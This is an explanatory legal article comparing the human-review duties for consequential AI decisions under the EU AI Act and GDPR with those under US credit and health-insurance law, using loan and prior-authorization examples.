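# Human review of consequential AI decisions under the EU AI Act and US healthcare and credit law

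## What kinds of human review do these laws require?

In human review of an AI decision, a person checks, makes, explains or reconsiders a decision that a computer system helped reach. EU and US law requires some form of human review for many consequential decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, such as refusing a loan or medical cover. Some of these rules, such as the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024, specifically address AI. Others are general credit and health insurance rules that cover AI because they apply however a decision is reached.

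Suppose a woman in the United States applies for a car loan on a bank's website. A model scores her application below the bank's cut-off, and the bank's software sends a refusal within a minute. Suppose also that a retired man is in a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that provides the federal health insurance for older people. His surgeon asks the plan for prior authorization, the insurer's check before treatment on whether the care is medically necessary and therefore covered. The plan's software concludes that the care is not medically necessary.

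Federal credit law does not require anyone at the bank to look at the woman's application before or after refusing it, but the bank must give her a truthful statement of its main reasons. The man's health plan cannot refuse his request until a physician or another qualified health professional has reviewed it. If the woman lived in Germany, she would have a right to human involvement under data protection law. In Denver, she could ask the bank for a human review after 1 January 2027, though the bank might have grounds to decline.

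These laws impose four separate duties. The first is to build and staff a system so that people can oversee it. The second is to have a qualified person make the decision. The third, imposed by credit law, is to state the true reasons for the decision. The fourth, imposed by data protection law and some state laws, is to reconsider the decision when the person affected asks. An organisation can fully meet any one of these duties and still breach another.

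### In the loop and on the loop

Most discussions of human review distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the difference in causal terms. The person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without them, while the person on the loop is a switch that can divert a process that otherwise runs without them. The paper illustrates this with two neighbouring levels on an established scale of automation. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At the next, it carries out its suggestion unless the operator objects within a short time. On the scale, this is one more step up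 in machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because at the higher level the operator's silence is enough for the system to act.

Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on the process being described. If an insurer's software approves requests automatically and sends every likely refusal to a physician, the physician is in the loop for refusals but has no part in the automatic approvals.

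Neither position guarantees that the person exercises any judgment. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A clerk who must approve every file, and always clicks "approve" without checking, is still in the loop. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Andrews interviews Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

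It is harder to say where human review fits when the system is an AI agent, which pursues a goal through a series of steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. An agent handling a loan application might fetch bank records, query a credit bureau, run the score and send the letter, and the lender could have a person review its work between any of these steps or not at all. Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too quickly, too opaquely and at too large a scale for a person to watch and react, so people would have to exercise more of their control in advance by setting limits on what the agent may do. They mention this idea only briefly and leave the argument for it to later work.

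### The four duties

The AI Act divides the duty to make oversight possible between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a company that sells a credit-scoring model is a provider, and the bank that runs the model on its customers is a deployer. These definitions have no separate category for agents, so an agent counts as an AI system if it fits that definition.

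Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, a category subject to the Act's main requirements. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Deployers must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. These duties therefore begin when the system is designed, before anyone has applied for anything, and last as long as it is in use.

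It does not make anyone look at every case. Overseers must be able to override an output or stop the system, which is a capacity they may rarely use. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. (Even this gives way for police, migration and border authorities where the law considers it disproportionate.)

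Baum and Laux argue that human oversight is by nature an on-the-loop role, although legal writing often equates it with a human in the loop. They say a person who has to approve each output is part of the process, which makes it harder to stand back and judge it. Article 14 uses neither phrase, but it mentions systems that only recommend and leave the decision to a person, so it seems to accommodate both arrangements. None of this applies yet to the borrower in Germany, because amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

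Health-insurance law, by contrast, reserves certain decisions about medical necessity for a qualified person. Under the federal Medicare Advantage rule, reproduced by FindLaw, a plan that expects to refuse all or part of a request as not medically necessary must first have a physician or other appropriate health professional review it. California's statute explicitly restricts software, which "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). Only a licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues may make that determination.

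Other states word the rule differently. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), Nebraska forbids insurers to use an AI output as the sole basis for such a refusal, while Texas forbids them to use AI to make adverse determinations, which are decisions to deny, reduce or end cover because the insurer finds the care not medically necessary. A ban on "sole" reliance leaves insurers more room to let a tool do most of the assessment. Seven states passed laws of this kind in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

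These rules bind insurers and, in California, the firms that do the reviewing for them. The Medicare and California rules require a person to review every refusal on medical grounds before it goes out, though not every request. The Medicare rule applies only when the insurer expects to refuse, and California allows plan staff who are not clinicians to approve care. Neither rule covers refusals on other grounds, such as when the policy excludes the service altogether.

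US federal law does not require a person to review a credit decision, although a statement of reasons can read as if someone had. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies when a creditor takes adverse action, chiefly by refusing credit or worsening its terms. The creditor must give the applicant the principal reasons, meaning the specific factors that mainly caused the action, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It must normally give this notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application.

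*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, contains the rule and its official commentary. Neither requires a human reviewer, and the commentary allows for decisions made without one. It permits both credit scoring systems and "judgmental systems", in which a person reviews the applicant's record. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to "automatic denial", the creditor must disclose that fact.

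A lender may still choose to use a human reviewer. Suppose it scores every application, refuses the lowest scorers outright and sends a middle band to a loan officer, who turns one of them down. The CFPB commentary then requires the denial notice to give reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment. Federal credit law does not require the lender to involve the officer, and the 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change that. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, in effect since 21 July 2026, and none of them concerns denial notices.

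The duty to reconsider, by contrast, lets the system decide but allows the person affected to request human intervention afterwards. Its best-known source is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which concerns solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. When the exception rests on a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result. The prohibition also encourages organisations to involve a human before a decision is made.

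Baum and Laux point out that a perfunctory gate could satisfy the wording of the first of these. Practitioners read it as requiring more, and Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher in Andrews's article, interprets the GDPR as requiring a "meaningful" level of involvement. The text may change. The European Commission proposed a reform in November 2025, which was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

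Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers lending, insurance and health care among other fields. If automated technology materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must on request offer "meaningful human review and reconsideration", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to override the decision and consider the primary evidence. The reviewer also must not default to the system's output, which amounts to a rule against automation bias. It is unclear how much "commercially reasonable" weakens this duty, and the state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that might settle it.

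Colorado requires human review only when someone asks for it, so the amount of review depends partly on how many people know they can ask. This duty to reconsider can apply in addition to the others. A Colorado lender may use its federal notice to satisfy the state's disclosure rules if the content is sufficient, but the notice does not satisfy the duty to reconsider.

### How far each law reaches

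The AI Act and the GDPR are EU regulations, so they apply in every member state without national legislation. Both can also apply to organisations outside the EU; Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes this about the AI Act. For example, an American company that sells its scoring model to a bank in Spain is a provider under the AI Act and has a provider's design duties.

US federal regulations are detailed rules that an agency writes under a statute passed by Congress. They apply in every state, but only to the businesses that the statute covers. Regulation B governs creditors, and the Medicare rule governs private Medicare plans. Neither of the provisions described above mentions AI. Agencies also issue guidance on how they interpret their rules, and they can withdraw it while the rule stays in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars on the reasons for credit refusals,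 one of them specifically about complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, but lenders must still give specific reasons because the statute and the regulation require it.

A state statute binds organisations that do business in the state or operate under its insurance laws. Federal law overrides it where the two conflict, and some state statutes provide for this in their own text. AGORA's copy of the California law requires insurers to follow federal health department rules on AI. The law applies to plans in Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes, only to the extent that any necessary federal approval is obtained and federal funding is not put at risk.

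State AI laws also face political opposition from the federal government. Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to set up an AI litigation task force and named Colorado's earlier AI law as an example of excessive regulation. xAI, an AI company, challenged that law in court, and a federal judge stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to the National Law Review. Colorado's governor signed the replacement law on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

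| Duty | Main sources | Who owes it | When it applies | Must a person look at every case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make oversight possible | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Before and during use; from December 2027 for stand-alone systems | No, apart from most remote biometric identification |
| Have a qualified person decide | Medicare Advantage rule; state insurance statutes | Health insurers | Before a refusal on medical grounds | Every such refusal under the Medicare and California rules, but not every approval |
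| State the true reasons | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditors | After the decision, normally within 30 days of a completed application | No |
| Reconsider on request | GDPR, Article 22; Colorado SB 26-189 from January 2027 | Organisations that use automated decisions | After the decision, when the person asks | No, only where someone asks; the GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions beforehand |

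## Which AI systems fall under the EU oversight duty, and from when?

The oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk either through product safety law, as AI in medical devices, toys and lifts can, or because its use is listed in Annex III. That list is exhaustive and includes credit scoring, some insurance decisions and decisions on public benefits.

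The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the most detailed reading of Article 6 so far. The legal deadline for the guidelines was 2 February, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). By 20 November the Commission had not adopted a final version, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but it has promised one by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to start from the Commission's reading.

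Both routes depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and the authorities can check the classification later.

### Medical devices and other regulated products

An AI system is high-risk by the product route if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that an outside body must assess under one of the safety laws listed in Annex I. These laws include the EU's medical device rules, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. AI in a device that the manufacturer can certify without an outside body is not high-risk by this route.

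The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed this route in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. In an infusion pump, for example, a feature that limits the dose would count, but one that rearranges the menus probably would not.

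The same regulation allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements for these products where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It can limit Articles 9 to 15, so the makers of some medical devices may end up following the oversight rules in device law instead of Article 14. A hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the device, because the power does not cover Article 26.

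Some systems could fit either route. Annex III lists emergency triage systems, which sort patients by urgency, and some of these are also medical devices. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would apply the product route to a triage system that is a medical device and needs outside assessment, and Annex III to any other triage system. The product route has a later start date.

### Public benefits, credit and insurance

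Annex III covers eight areas, and point 5 deals with access to essential services. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or private bodies acting on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list doesn't include the word "deny", but the European Commission interprets it as covering denials.

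A system can fall under this point without making the final decision. The Commission gives the example of a system that assesses applications for healthcare and picks out those an external body should examine in depth. It is high-risk even though a case handler decides whether to forward each file. Another example is a system that flags applications for sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent, since a flag can delay or suspend payment.

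Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score. It would cover the model that scored the car-loan application in the earlier example if the bank had used it in Germany. It also covers a credit agency's model when the agency passes the score to another party, such as a landlord or phone company, that makes the decision.

The European Commission interprets point 5(b) as covering only essential services. Mortgages, ordinary consumer loans and overdrafts count as essential, while premium credit cards and holiday loans do not. This limit appears only in the heading of point 5, not in the wording of 5(b), so a court might read 5(b) more broadly. Point 5(b) does not cover systems that assess only companies or systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud. It also does not cover a system that only sets the interest rate, even if the system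 relies on a credit score, but it does cover one that produces the score and sets the rate in a single integrated process.

Point 5(c) covers both risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, with no exception for fraud detection. The draft defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, deny, revoke or deliver insurance, and on what terms. An insurer that uses AI to decide whether to accept a customer with diabetes, or how much to charge her, is therefore using a high-risk system.

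### Refusals of insurance claims

If the same insurer later uses AI to refuse the customer's claim for an operation, the system is probably not high-risk. The European Commission excludes claims management from point 5(c), reasoning that checking whether a claim is valid under the policy, or how much to pay, differs from assessing risk or setting a price. It accepts that the outcome "might affect the enjoyment of the health insurance".

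The draft's example explicitly excludes claims handling, and an authority is unlikely to ignore it. A claimant could still argue that refusing to pay for surgery harms the performance of an insurance contract, which the draft elsewhere mentions as a reason for high-risk status. The Commission's definition of risk assessment also includes decisions on whether to "deliver" insurance services. The draft has no example of prior authorization, where the insurer decides before the treatment, but the same exclusion would probably apply because the insurer is still deciding whether the policy covers the care.

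By contrast, a public health fund that refuses the operation may fall under point 5(a) as a public authority deciding on a healthcare service. So could a private insurer that runs part of a public scheme. Patients with the same illness and the same refusal may therefore have different protection depending on who insures them.

The EU oversight duty will cover credit models but not private insurers' claims software, although data protection law may still give claimants a right to human intervention. This is nearly the reverse of the American rules, which require human review before a medical refusal but not before a credit refusal. The European Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses that meet the Act's conditions, so it could extend the duty to this claims software without a new law.

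### The four exemptions

A system can match a use in Annex III and still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system is intended for one of four limited roles:

- A narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates. Scoring or ranking the documents goes beyond this.
- Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by tidying the language of a finished decision without changing its outcome.
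- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. The standard example is a check for anomalies in a teacher's grading.
- Preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on the individual case is not preparation.

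Any one of these exceptions is enough. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They all rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence the decision's outcome.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation or reliability. Simply sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but credit scoring almost certainly is, because it uses personal data to predict whether someone will repay. The exemptions are therefore of little use to providers of scoring models and matter mainly for the software around those models.

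A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but still requires registration. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can order corrections and impose a penalty.

### Adding a human reviewer

A lender's credit-scoring model remains high-risk even if an employee approves every decision, according to paragraphs 70 and 71 of the European Commission's draft. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which is the same whether or not a loan officer signs off on the result. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk, so providing that oversight cannot exempt the system.

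Human involvement can still matter indirectly, as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. In one of the Commission's examples, a system summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits. It qualifies for an exemption because it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

If the system in this example is exempt, the high-risk rules, including the oversight duties, do not apply to it. The exemption therefore relies on a human check that Article 14 does not protect. A busy case handler might show automation bias by starting to trust the summaries and no longer opening the reports. The provider, who classified the system before it went on sale, may never find out.

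### A loan pipeline split into modules

Splitting a system into small parts does not avoid the rules either. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission treats several linked AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Paragraph 76 allows an exception for procedural or preparatory functions, but only if they are genuinely separable and do not feed into outputs that influence the case.

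Suppose a German bank uses six AI modules from different suppliers to handle car loans, and a loan officer approves each final decision. The Commission's rules and examples suggest the results below, though it does not analyze a pipeline like this one.

| Module | Taken alone | As part of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that explains the form to applicants | Outside point 5(b) | Still outside if it plays no part in the scoring |
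| Reader that turns payslips into figures | Exempt as a narrow procedural task | High-risk, because its figures feed the score |
| Detector of forged documents | Outside, as fraud detection | Probably still outside if it remains a distinct system |
| Tool that values the car | Outside if it assesses only the car | Unclear if its output helps decide the loan |
| Model that scores the applicant | High-risk | High-risk |
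| Tool that sets the interest rate | Outside, as pricing alone | High-risk if it forms one integrated process with the scoring |

The payslip reader shows why the Commission looks at the whole system. If it misreads a monthly income of €3,200 as €320, the scoring model may work correctly and still reject a good applicant. A loan officer who oversees only the scoring model would be unlikely to notice the error.

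The rule could also narrow the exemption for procedural tasks. The Act lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a harmless task, but people usually structure data in order to use it for something. If feeding a score is enough to lose the exemption, few document-reading systems in lending will keep it. It would help if the final guidelines clarified where the exemption ends.

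Replacing the pipeline with an AI agent that chooses which module to call would not change much. The European Commission applies paragraph 75 to agentic systems if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, paragraph 90 goes further and denies the exemptions to any system in "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about purpose. But it also refers back to paragraph 72, which covers a different subject, so the omission looks more like loose drafting than a stricter rule for agents.

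### Turning a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use

Many companies will instruct a general-purpose AI assistant to assess credit applicants instead of buying a credit-scoring product. Article 25 treats these companies as providers, because it gives the provider's obligations to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The same obligations apply to a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

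A bank that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rate borrowers therefore becomes a provider as well as a deployer. It must meet the provider's design duties for a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

The amended Article 25, as the European Parliament and Council adopted it in the Omnibus, requires the original provider to give such a bank technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI models and tools. It has no such exemption, but a supplier that has forbidden the use seems unlikely to sign an agreement. Breaching either paragraph can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover,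 according to Legal 500.

The seller of the general tool may be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The European Commission considers high-risk uses part of a tool's intended purpose if the seller presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. For example, a company whose terms prohibit credit decisions but whose website shows its assistant ranking loan applicants would be the provider of a high-risk system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

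### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons in the regulation's recitals. Technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The standards matter because a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026, but have not yet published one on human oversight.

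The late standards are a fair reason for some delay, especially for small companies that would otherwise have to guess what effective oversight requires. But standards are only one way to show compliance, and Article 14 could bind providers without them. The new dates are fixed, as Legal 500 stresses, so the rules will start whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027, and people refused a loan will have gone 16 months without the protection.

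Some borrowers could wait much longer. Under Article 111(2), the rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council explain that what counts is the date the first unit of that type and model went on the market. A company that first sells a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore sell the same model to new banks in 2029, and neither the company nor the banks would have to meet the high-risk rules unless its design changed significantly. This gives companies an incentive to launch early and avoid significant changes to old models.

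How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change, which matters for models that lenders regularly retrain. The European Commission says only that the banking-law definition of a material change will be relevant for credit-scoring models that banks also use to calculate their capital. The exemption has no fixed end date for a private lender's model, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed.

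## What does Article 14 require of those who build and use a high-risk system?

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to do so. The Digital Omnibus postponed both duties but did not change the wording of Article 14, according to the marked-up copy of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also did not change Articles 12 and 13, which cover the logs and instructions that overseers depend on.

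The general duty, in paragraph 1, is for the provider to include suitable "human-machine interface tools", such as screens, alerts and controls, so that people can oversee the system for as long as it is in use. The aim, in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a company that sells a scoring model for car loans might foresee that some banks will also use it on mortgage applicants.

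Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore a backstop and does not excuse a poor model. The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives two practical reasons for this: flawed systems often make subtle errors that even well-trained users miss, and organisations may test a system less carefully if they expect someone to catch its mistakes later.

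Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a scoring tool might be built to hold back any refusal where the applicant's stated income conflicts with their bank statements. The provider might also tell the bank to have a second officer recheck a sample of refusals every week. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before selling the system.

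### The five abilities, applied to a credit-scoring tool

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a German bank buys a tool that scores car-loan applicants and refuses those below a cut-off, and the bank assigns a loan officer to oversee it. The Act does not discuss such a case, so the examples below only illustrate how its wording might apply.

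Under point (a), the officer must be able to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. She might need to know that it predicts poorly for self-employed people because the provider trained it mostly on employees. She should also be able to see if refusals suddenly double. A tool would probably fail this requirement if it showed her one file at a time, with no totals, or if it came with only an overall accuracy figure and no description of where it performs poorly.

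Point (b) concerns automation bias, particularly in systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers. The officer must be able to "remain aware" that she may rely too much on the score. A screen that displayed a large red "REFUSE" before she opened the file, with the confirm button already selected, would make that harder.

Under point (c), the officer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the tool gives an applicant 580, she needs to know what the number measures and what lowered it, so a score alone would not meet the requirement. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends counterfactual explanations in its non-binding guide to Article 14. One such explanation would be that the applicant would have passed with €200 less in monthly debt payments. But the EDPS warns that a coherent explanation may make users too confident in a result that is wrong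 for an unusual case.

Under point (d), the officer must be able to leave the tool out and assess someone by hand, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act does not define these verbs, but on a natural reading, she disregards a score by giving it no weight, overrides a refusal by approving the loan instead, and reverses a refusal by undoing it after it has taken effect. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for automated compliance checks, treats them as three separate functions and reports a gap unless each works within the time available. If the bank's software sends refusals within a minute but the officer has to ask the IT department to change one, which takes a week, the applicant may lose the car in the meantime.

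Point (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a scoring tool, that probably means new applications wait for staff to handle them. The tool would fail this requirement if halting it meant that every unfinished application was refused by default.

Paragraph 5 adds the two-person check for remote biometric identification described earlier. The two people must verify the match separately, so a supervisor who countersigns a colleague's finding without looking at the images does not meet the requirement.

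### The instructions and logs that overseers need

The officer can know about the tool's weakness with self-employed applicants only if the provider has tested for it and told the bank. Article 13 therefore requires instructions for use that state the system's expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

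Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the deployer monitor its use. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The provider of a credit-scoring tool has to decide which events are relevant. *ComplianceAtlas* treats fields such as the operator's identity as mandatory for logs in general, which goes further than the wording of Article 12.

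*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can comply with Article 12 and still be of little use for oversight. Suppose the bank's log contains the applicant's number, the score, the time and the word "refused". An inspector would learn almost nothing from it about whether the officer could have caught a misread payslip. The log would need to connect the refusal to the income figure the tool used, the document that figure came from and what the officer saw. The paper does not claim that Article 12 requires this much detail, but it argues that an organisation without such records cannot show that effective oversight of the decision was possible.

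### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. It does not define the competence, training, authority and support that overseers must have. For the loan officer, competence and training would presumably include knowing how to assess an application without the score, and support would include enough time. On authority, the EDPS points out that people can use a power to override only if they do not fear the consequences within their organisation.

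A deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, and it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people so.

If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately. The Act defines these to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a deployer could have to report that a scoring tool has been marking down women who took maternity leave.

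The law deems a financial institution to have met the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Many organisations that use credit-scoring tools will therefore look to those rules for monitoring. Financial institutions must still meet the separate duty to assign competent people with authority and support.

### Does "effectively overseen" mean a person must check every decision?

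Paragraph 1 of Article 14 almost certainly does not require a person to approve every output before it takes effect. Paragraph 4 refers to an ability to override the system "in any particular situation", and a person can have that ability without using it. Paragraph 5 also supports this reading, because it introduces the two-person check with the words "in addition". If paragraph 1 already required approval of every output, there would have been little need to require confirmation for one type of system.

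AESIA broadly agrees and says human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. But in its comments on automation bias, it says the people who use a system must make the final decision. The two passages are consistent only if the comments on automation bias are about systems that make recommendations.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, identifies a weakness in this reading. An authority can confirm that the bank appointed and trained an overseer, but it cannot easily tell whether she would recognise a bad refusal. He argues that this ability fades when the system works well, presumably because overseers then get little practice at finding errors.

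Baum and Laux argue that an overseer who can intervene may protect people better than one who approves every output, because approval can be perfunctory. They require an overseer to be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially.

The argument is clearest when the error is a pattern across many decisions. An officer who signs off 200 refusals a day may find each one plausible, while a colleague who approves no decisions but compares refusal rates across the city might notice that the tool has started to reject nearly everyone from one district.

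However, the comparison is between a well-prepared overseer and a careless approver. It shows that human approval is not enough, but not that a careful approver protects people less than a careful overseer. Baum and Laux also acknowledge that monitoring is hard. Someone who only watches has to stay alert without the engagement of taking part, and after long exposure to a system, her judgments of risk may come to match its outputs.

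Timing is another difficulty. Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring from periodic review, such as a weekly audit, which can improve future decisions but comes too late to change past ones. An applicant wrongly refused on Monday gains nothing from Friday's audit unless the bank reopens her case. The word "reverse" in paragraph 4 suggests that overseers must at least be able to reopen such cases.

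Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight when the person handling cases must also oversee the system. At the bank, loan officers could handle individual files while a separate team looks for patterns across them. This arrangement seems the most sensible for a lender, and Article 14 allows it. The arrangement would not necessarily satisfy data protection law, which has its own test for whether a decision is solely automated.

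### Does awareness of automation bias mean preventing it?

On its face, point (b) requires very little. The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system, but the clause does not mention reducing that tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the most detailed critique of this clause.

Their main objection is that the clause puts the duty only on providers. Automation bias depends partly on the interface and instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, training, tiredness and whether people have to answer for their decisions, which the deployer influences much more. Providers may treat the clause as a duty to notify and simply add a warning to the manual.

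They also question why the Act mentions only automation bias. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the drafting history does not explain the choice. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A cautious provider might fill its screens with warnings that lead officers to reject sound results, which would harm the bank and some applicants.

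Enforcement is harder still, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Often nobody can be sure what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. With such small numbers, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. If she lets it stand, it is very hard to show whether she used her judgment or deferred to the machine.

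For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect any proof to come from expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of the work. For instance, timestamps might show that an officer confirmed 60 refusals in ten minutes.

The best reply to the critique comes largely from Article 14 itself. Paragraph 4 exists "for the purpose of implementing" paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight, so a warning that has no effect does not comply. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that Article 14 requires measures that actually make automation bias less likely. They read Article 26 in this light, so that a deployer's duty to provide competence, training and support includes addressing automation bias as far as the deployer controls its causes.

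The lawmakers had some reason to leave detailed measures against automation bias out of the Act. Researchers still disagree about what causes the bias and how to reduce it, so such measures might soon have been out of date. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that the Act may name only this bias because it is the error that shifts decisions from people to machines. The lawmakers may have been more willing to tolerate mistakes that people make on their own.

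This reading is persuasive, though no court has tested it. Under it, providers probably must take reasonable steps that work, but need not guarantee that officers never defer to a bad score. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" would make a stricter duty hard to defend.

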